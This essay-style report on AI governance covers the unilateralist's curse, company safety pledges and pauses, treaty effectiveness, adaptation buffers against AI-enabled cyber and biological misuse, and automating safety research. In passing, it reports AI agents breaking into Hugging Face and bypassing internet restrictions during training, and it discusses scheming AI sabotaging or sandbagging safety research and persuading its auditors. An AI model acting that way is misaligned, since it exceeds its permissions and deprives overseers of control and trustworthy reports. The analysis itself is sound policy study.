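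Loss of control is the hardest case to classify. It follows the weakest-link rule if one runaway system could overpower everyone else. If careful developers' systems could contain it, a few strong defenders might be enough, and one careless company would matter much less. The answer depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage at the runaway system's level of ability, which nobody knows yet. Until then, planning for the weakest link is safer, because the damage from wrongly relying on a few defenders could be permanent.

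### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can be the weakest link without being greedy or careless. Suppose several well-meaning people could each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgment, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

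Suppose that several developers could each publish the same dangerous model. The true value of publishing it is V, which is negative, but each developer's estimate of V includes an independent random error. If F(−V) is the chance that a developer's error is too small to make publication look worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N developers publishes is:

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each developer has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does is about 50% with four developers and 58% with five.

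Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one who thought they would do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a good plan. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the one with the lowest opinion of it can block it even if the other four support it. If AI companies agreed to pause only if all of them did, a single company that sincerely doubted the plan could prevent the pause.

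Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence, though this may be dangerous when the evidence is the secret. They can demand a larger apparent benefit before acting alone. In one version of the model, a person should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. They can also let the group decide, for example by majority vote, and comply even if they disagree. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in the 1970s did something similar.

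Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their admission to argue that acting alone has usually done good.

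For AI, the better guide to whether someone should act alone is whether others can correct the mistake if that person is wrong. Nobody can take back a published model, but experts can investigate a mistaken warning and reject it. A society can therefore require developers to get outside agreement before they publish a dangerous model, and still be consistent in protecting an employee who reports one without getting anyone's agreement first.

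### Officers and national leaders

Sometimes only one person has to act well. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm and reported it as one. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, later said that the captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer also aboard, helped calm the captain.

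Both events were probably less clear-cut than the popular versions. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors could have waited for ground radar, which would have shown no missiles. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that Soviet leaders would never have ordered a nuclear strike on the evidence of a single system, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Orlov's story became widely known only about forty years later, and other veterans have disputed that the captain came close to firing.

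Neither story shows what another officer would have done in the same position. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) approaches this question for national leaders by studying those who died in office from illness or an accident. The timing of such deaths usually has little to do with the economy, so if growth then changes by more than chance would explain, the leader probably made a difference.

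"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) examined 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or accidents since the Second World War, and found that economic growth changed after their deaths. A difference of one standard deviation in leader quality was associated with a large difference in yearly growth, about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strong in autocracies, but there was no clear effect in democracies. Economic growth is very different from nuclear war or AI, and 57 deaths is a small sample once split by type of government. Still, the result fits the idea that leaders matter more where institutions constrain them less.

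AI companies differ in who can block a decision. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its shareholders cannot overrule him. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but staff and investors made the decision unworkable. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

### A pledge under competition

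Anthropic's safety policy is a good test of how much competition constrains even a company that wants to be careful. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026.

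Anthropic's main reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

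The example of the five imaginary developers gives this argument some support, because under the weakest-link rule one developer's caution helps much less when the others are careless. If the other four each have a 90% chance of acting safely, a developer that raises its own chance from 50% to 90% raises the chance that all five act safely from 33% to 59%. If the other four are each at 50%, the same effort raises it only from about 3% to 6%.

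But every developer can use this argument, including the careless ones who make it true for the others. It also assumes that a company does enough good by staying at the frontier to make up for the risk it adds. Anthropic may be right about that, but it has a strong commercial interest in believing it.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter thought that a promise to delay would make little sense if it lapsed whenever rivals did not delay too. Another reading was that such promises were always meant mainly to prepare the way for regulation. Either way, the policy was voluntary and Anthropic could rewrite it, and by the end of May 2026 it had issued three further versions.

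A company could instead promise to pause if its main rivals do. That would remove the fear of falling behind, but only if each company could check what the others were doing inside their data centres.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies paused in the summer and autumn of 2026, which suggests that competition does not fully determine what companies do. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, six months after it had dropped its pledge.

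In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says this was because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

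These decisions show that executives have some freedom, but they are weaker evidence that an executive would accept a serious loss for safety. The companies' own systems had attacked outsiders, so carrying on would have exposed them to lawsuits, regulators and angry customers. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. And the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks, too short for a rival to gain a decisive lead. A year-long pause in response to a danger that had not yet caused public embarrassment would be a much harder test.

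Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to share this view of what one company can do. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first, which would lose it little ground to rivals. The other two steps depend on people Amodei does not control.

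ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to anything. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Zuckerberg instead implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

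If every leading developer has to slow down, Zuckerberg's refusal matters more than Altman's reply. But if slowing the two or three most advanced companies is enough, the refusal matters only once Meta catches up with them. Amodei could not slow the industry on his own with an essay, but within days he got a competitor to say it would accept outside evaluators.

Employees made their own appeal in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A letter does not bind a company, but frontier developers depend on a small number of skilled people, who have power when they act together. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and got their chief executive reinstated. It would be harder to unite employees behind a long pause, which could reduce the value of their shares and send the most impatient of them to a competitor.

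### Which treaties achieve their aims

Companies in different countries can rely on one another's restraint only if their governments cooperate, usually through treaties. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured what treaties had achieved, 82 of which reported enough detail to combine statistically. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.

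Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design associated with better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

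These findings call for some caution. Countries choose which treaties to join, so those that sign may differ from those that don't in ways the studies could not fully control for. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, 53 treaties were analysed, out of more than 250,000 in existence. Some benefits, such as a war that did not happen, are also hard to measure. An average effect of zero can include a few treaties that worked very well.

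The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of success. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) attributes much of this success to the treaty's effect on incentives. Members could not trade in the restricted chemicals, or in products containing them, with countries that stayed outside. Each country that joined therefore made it more expensive for the rest to stay out. Members never had to carry out the threat, but it was believable because they also wanted a trade ban to keep production from moving abroad.

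Poorer countries got help as well as threats. A fund paid the costs of switching to other chemicals. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance* that more than 140 developing countries also had ten extra years before they had to start cutting. Members met regularly to tighten the limits and add new chemicals as the science improved.

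Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much under Kyoto was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could demand a generous one and escape the penalty. Under world trade rules, the injured country imposes the penalty itself. When the United States put illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on products such as Florida oranges, and President Bush withdrew the American tariffs before the European ones took effect.

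The ozone treaty also had an easier task than most. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger that was simple to explain, strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries, some of which would have gained even by acting alone. According to Barrett, the companies that made the old chemicals were also best placed to sell the new ones. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues acknowledge some uncertainty about how much the treaty itself sped up the reductions.

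An AI treaty would lack several of these advantages. Scientists disagree about the danger, and no substitute offers the same profits or military power as a more capable model. But the treaty could still copy the trade ban, for example by denying advanced chips to countries that refused to join. This would work best while few countries can make the chips, and members would have to accept the lost sales.

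Most frontier AI comes from only two countries, the United States and China, which may be an advantage. Hoffman and colleagues found some sign that treaties work better when fewer countries negotiate them. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. They could settle limits on training the most powerful models between themselves, but far more countries would have to act to prevent misuse of models that are already public.

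### How a society influences the few who decide

A society can do a good deal to influence a decision that only a few people make if it starts early enough, because it has a say in who those people are. Petrov was an engineer, and he later said that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. His background was not why the Soviet Union put him on duty that night, but a society could deliberately choose people who question their instruments. Voters, company boards and investors influence who will be in charge when an AI system behaves dangerously, and whether that person got the job by taking risks.

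The few also depend on others for what they know. At OpenAI, the staff who handled a security incident in early July 2026 did not know what colleagues had noticed in May. An executive with honest test results, staff who are not afraid to report bad news and independent experts to consult will make fewer mistakes than an equally careful executive without them. Good collective epistemics provides this support, which helps even when a decision has to be made in minutes, because most of the knowledge was gathered beforehand.

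Laws and inspectors can then stop some of the bad decisions that remain. If a regulator prevented half of the unsafe decisions by the five imaginary developers, each one's chance of acting safely would rise from 90% to 95%, and the chance that all five acted safely would rise from 59% to 77%. But if the regulator had no power over one of them, and that developer had only a 50% chance of acting safely, the chance that all five did would be 41%. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September gives no one the power to stop an unsafe decision.

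Society has the least influence over a decision that is secret, quick and irreversible, made by someone who answers to nobody. It has much more influence over a training run that takes months, needs a large data centre and employs hundreds of people, any of whom might object. A society that wants a say in what the few decide should therefore use its influence while AI development still depends on so many other people.

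## Limiting the damage once dangerous capabilities spread

AI development depends on many people only while powerful models are expensive to build, and the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each with more computing power than GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

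The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability. A government that watches the most advanced developers will always have only a few to watch, but to keep everyone from using AI to attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year as that capability spreads. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with a few enrichment plants, but would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

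Safeguards built into a model don't solve the problem. Some developers leave them out, and small teams can cheaply remove them from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Models also leak, as Meta's Llama did onto the internet a week after Meta gave it to researchers who asked for it.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want societies to put more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the harm from capabilities that have already spread. They compare controls on developers to cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and adaptation to preparing for the warming that happens anyway. Adaptation also preserves more of AI's benefits than limiting what models can do. A model that can't help with virology is less useful to terrorists, but also to people trying to cure diseases.

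### From use to harm

In Bernardi and colleagues' framework, someone develops a capability, it spreads, and someone uses it in a way that could do harm. That use may cause an initial harm, which then has a wider impact. Controls on developers affect development and spread. Adaptation applies to the later stages, when people can avoid the dangerous use, defend against it or remedy its effects.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The table applies it to an electricity grid.

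| Type of measure | What it changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | How often anyone attempts an attack | Agreements between countries to track down and prosecute cyberterrorists |
| Defend | How often an attempt puts the grid out of action | AI tools that find and repair flaws; networks through which operators share warnings |
| Remedy | How much harm a power cut does | Backup power for hospitals; practice in restarting the grid; compensation |

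Suppose terrorists attempt 20 attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success does $200 million of damage. The expected damage is 20 × 0.1 × $200 million, or $400 million a year. If measures to reduce the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success each achieve a 30% reduction, the expected damage falls to about $137 million a year. Operators relying on defence alone would have to stop about two-thirds of the attacks that now succeed to achieve the same result. Several moderately effective measures can therefore reduce damage as much as one very effective measure. The calculation is too optimistic if the measures share a weakness, for example if a power cut also disables the network that operators use to warn one another.

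New models bring new dangers, so a society has to keep revising its measures. Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle: assess the risks, compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure how well they work. In the grid example, a test might show that a new model can find flaws in the control software. Officials would compare the cost of replacing the software with the cost of adding manual switches. If they chose the switches, they would install them and hold a drill, then use any problems it revealed to inform the next assessment. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to carry out this cycle, which makes the term close in meaning to "adaptive capacity."

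Carrying out a measure can take much longer than choosing it. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were common knowledge. But people can also start early. Two American research agencies paid for work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding flaws. Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well any of them would work.

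### How long defenders have

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might help power companies and hospitals improve their security, build the newest AI capabilities into ordinary security software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Toner opposes trying to stop the spread of such capabilities indefinitely, but she supports modest delays that lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts would also give people more time by letting them start preparing before the capability exists.

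Recent estimates put the buffer at several months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January. For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives a lag of 4 to 7 months for two Chinese models, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025.

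The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The other Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on this attack than a model seven months older that was not even at the frontier, so its lag there was longer than the published range suggests. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so these results do not show that a model could successfully attack a well-protected company.

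Other estimates suggest a longer buffer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public tests show. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed US models.

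An open-weight model that is weaker than the best closed model can still be dangerous if it is good enough to break into a particular hospital. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026) describes a test in which a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of its objectives in simulated company networks, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. Each attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

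Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how quickly people can use it. Let L be the lag, a the delay before an operator learns what the new model can find, and r the time the operator then needs for repairs. The operator is exposed for

a + r − L

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less.

| Lag (L) | Delay before access (a) | Time for repairs (r) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | None | 9 months | 4 months |
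| 5 months | 3 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 5 months | None | 4 months | None |
| 9 months | None | 9 months | None |

In the top row, the operator is still exposed for four months even though defenders have access immediately. Delaying the release of the open-weight model by another four months would protect this operator completely, and so would finishing the repairs in five months.

A slow operator falls further behind with each new set of flaws. Suppose a new frontier model reveals another set every six months, and the operator can repair only one set at a time. With the lag and repair time in the top row, it is exposed to the first set for four months, the second for seven and the third for ten. It can't catch up unless it learns to repair each set in less than six months.

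The formula also assumes that attackers have to wait for an open-weight model to find the flaw, but a published fix can show them where it is. According to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix for its Firefox browser, to protect people who update slowly. Firefox's code is public, though, so anyone can see what changed.

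In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, to test how much such fixes help an attacker. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, in less than two days and for about $1,000 of computing each. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a separate flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla repaired. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, despite around $100,000 of spending. The researchers advise software companies to keep fixes private until they are ready to release, and to release them faster. Users then have to install the fixes within days, no matter how far open-weight models are behind the frontier.

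### Who got the restricted models first

AI companies can deliberately create a buffer by giving defenders a model before anyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and write working exploits. Its Project Glasswing programme gave the model to large American firms including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase. Mozilla, which also had access, repaired 423 security bugs in Firefox that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* (2026). Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

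The 13 Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more software flaws than expected when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not get the model, according to a study described in a post that Mediafax reproduced. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was only about 40%. The smaller figure is more believable because those firms are more like the Glasswing firms, though Anthropic chose the participants and may have picked those best able to use the model. The study also counted flaws that firms disclosed, not flaws they repaired. Other companies benefited too, because independent researchers who had been hunting for bugs in the 13 firms' software moved on to software made by others.

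OpenAI also restricted the most dangerous abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. In November, it gave selected security customers GPT-6 Cyber, the version of Astra that found the Java flaw. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated all 81 flaws as high severity and has released fixes for many of them. The model found them after the spring's repairs to Firefox, so Mozilla's talk of a decisive win was at least premature. The 81 might be nearly the last serious flaws in Firefox, or the next model might find as many again.

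The work on Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, was much less complete. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI had reported 304 critical flaws to the maintainers, with proposed fixes, and was still working on the rest.

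The staged releases were therefore most useful to companies that write important software and have engineers to fix it. A hospital benefits only when it installs the fixes, and it gets none for a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, was an early test of what happens when such a buffer ends. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that it reached the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. If so, the buffer lasted about four months. Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months would instead put GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview.

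Before the October wave of critical flaws, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. Afterwards he largely stood by this, though nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes ahead. He thought the chaos had so far affected only people running large digital products. The October wave is hard to interpret because defenders would also have disclosed more flaws if they had searched harder.

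### Why biological defence takes longer

A programmer can write a fix for a software flaw once and send it to millions of computers at almost no cost, and the model that found the flaw can often help to write the fix. AI gives much less help with biological defence, which depends on physical supplies such as masks that a model can't make or stockpile, even if it can explain how to make a virus. The COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists developed faster than any before them, still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first approval in Britain, and factories then had to produce the doses.

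With a buffer of about five months, it makes sense for governments to start with measures that work against many diseases, because they can begin these without knowing which virus an attacker would choose. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, improving monitoring for outbreaks, and researching broad treatments such as a universal flu vaccine. In 2025 she thought governments should already have begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

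A society has more chances to prevent a biological attack than a cyberattack, because a biological attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as information. One safeguard is DNA synthesis screening, in which suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. But governments have to write rules for it, and an attacker can order from whichever supplier screens least carefully.

An outbreak is also harder to stop than a cyberattack. An operator can disconnect a compromised server, but a government can slow an outbreak only by asking people to change how they live. If infections double every five days, a government that takes 30 days to respond faces 64 times as many cases as on the first day.

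Bengio and colleagues judged early in 2026 that efforts to make societies resilient to AI were uneven and largely untested. The PHP attacks of October have since tested some cyber defences. Governments have much less evidence about how their biological defences would perform against an attack that used AI.

### Slow adoption and its limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think societies will usually have enough time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because researchers first have to turn a new method into a useful product and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners similarly took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are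 most dangerous, since managers and regulators there demand the most evidence.

They therefore make resilience their main strategy and prefer defences close to the harm. An email provider, for example, can filter out messages that lead to fraudulent sites, whereas a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a salesman or a thief. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on organisations that might fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium gave governments something physical to control.

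Slow adoption gives less protection against misuse than against accidents. A hospital may protect patients from an AI system's mistakes by taking years to let it treat them, but criminals can use the same technology without anyone's approval. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI for medicine will probably also be slow to adopt it for security. Slow adoption also did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, since the AI agents that broke in came mainly from a research model that no customer had adopted.

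A more serious objection is that resilience depends on recovering from failures and learning from them, which may not always be possible. An engineered epidemic could spread around the world before anyone had finished assessing it, and a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to recover. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some dangers could do irreversible damage if left unchecked even briefly. Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems more capable than people, or if several new threats arrived within a few years.

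Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this kind of catastrophe is speculative. They expect organisations to require AI systems to work reliably in minor tasks before trusting them with important decisions, and to keep control through ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions. They also argue that resilience is useful even to people who disagree with them about the future of AI, while strict controls on who may have AI would do damage if the fears behind those controls were wrong.

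Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that resilience is generally useful, since backup power helps a hospital whatever caused the power cut. Their expectation about control looks weaker after the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's monitoring was slow to catch. But the companies recovered and tightened their safeguards, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to deal with such failures. We can't tell from this incident whether people would also recover if the system were much more capable.

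Resilience and restriction also work together more often than this debate suggests. In the exposure formula, restriction lengthens the lag and resilience shortens the time repairs take. But if a harm can't be repaired, a longer lag only postpones it, and people have to prevent the harm itself. Toner allows for this by supporting some controls aimed at the frontier. Limits on chip exports can reduce the number of organisations able to build the enormous data centres that frontier models need, though they can't stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement.

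## How AI itself changes a society's ability to respond

AI can help a society fix its software, but it can also weaken the institutions that decide what to fix. So a society's competence may change a great deal as AI advances. Carlsmith thinks advanced AI could significantly improve backdrop capacity, for instance by making good advice plentiful, but could also degrade it.

### Using AI to make AI safer

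AI companies use their models to help build better models, which can then help even more. In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues for trying extremely hard to create a second feedback loop alongside this one, in which AI systems do safety research, test other models for dangers and help governments monitor agreements. This would make it safer to build stronger systems, which could do more of the same work.

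Safety work has to keep pace with the development of more capable AI systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith fears that AI will massively speed up that development while safety work still depends on a small number of slow humans.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a project takes people T months. AI then does most of it k times as fast, but people still have to do a share h themselves, such as checking the results. If the two kinds of work can't overlap, the project now takes this many months:

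T × (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)

The table applies this to a new model that would take people 12 months to build and 12 months to make safe.

| Project | Share people must do | Time if AI is 20 times as fast | Time if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | 10% | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |
| Making it safe | 40% | 5.2 months | 4.8 months |
| Making it safe, with less human checking | 20% | 2.9 months | 2.4 months |

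Without AI, the project to build a model and the project to learn how to make it safe finish together. With AI 20 times as fast, the model is ready about three and a half months before anyone knows how to make it safe, and even faster AI would not shorten this wait. Halving the share of safety work that people must do would cut the wait to about one month.

That share depends on how easily people can tell good research from bad. Some work has a clear measure of success, such as a model's test score. In experimental science, researchers can check whether predictions come true. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people can only think and argue, and they often still disagree. Safety research includes all three kinds. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part, and hopes that automated researchers could then run many experiments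 on how to check the other kinds.

Companies also have commercial reasons to solve part of this problem, since a model that cheats or flatters its users is a poor researcher in any field. But Carlsmith warns that they may solve it too late, after AI has begun to speed up its own development.

Checking an AI system's research is much harder if the system is scheming, because it might sabotage the work or deliberately perform below its ability. Even trustworthy AI researchers would need enough computing power, staff and time, so Carlsmith thinks developers would still have to hold back. AI could also help with holding back, for example by monitoring a global pause. But if governments could already arrange a pause and mainly lack the will, he doubts AI labour alone would help much.

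Forecasting has a similar limit, because people can score forecasters only on questions that are answered soon. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so an 80% forecast of an event that happened scores 0.04, while a 30% forecast scores 0.49. Developers can use thousands of such scores to improve an AI forecaster, but they can't score its forecasts of extinction, just as they can't score a superforecaster's. AI forecasters might therefore be most useful on narrower questions, such as when an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Cyber. Hospitals could use that forecast to estimate how long they have to prepare.

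### Arguing against AI

Societies settle many decisions by argument, and AI systems are now very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with AI about a non-political topic.

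The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching. During the coaching they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The third experiment used professional fundraisers.

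| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | Additional change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In the last experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence, although their firm had collected money for the charity for years.

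AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its advantage over those who had been coached disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that they had been lied to.

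This is a problem for the second loop, because people who check AI research also have to judge arguments that AI systems make. A misaligned system might persuade its own auditors. Trained auditors who can look up each claim should do better than survey participants, but checking claims takes time, which the auditors in the example above lack.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change a society's opinions for long, though it could still matter just before a vote, and repeated conversations might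 have a more lasting effect.

The experiments also favoured AI in some ways. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and a human fundraiser may do better in person. Participants were paid volunteers who typically spent about 14 minutes on a political discussion, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much attention.

### Correcting and spreading false beliefs

AI can also use facts to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. They gave these reasons to an AI system and told it to argue against the theory, while a control group discussed something else with AI. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that belief fell by an average of 20% among 2,190 Americans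 and that the effect lasted at least two months. Fact-checkers found that 99% of a sample of the AI's claims were true.

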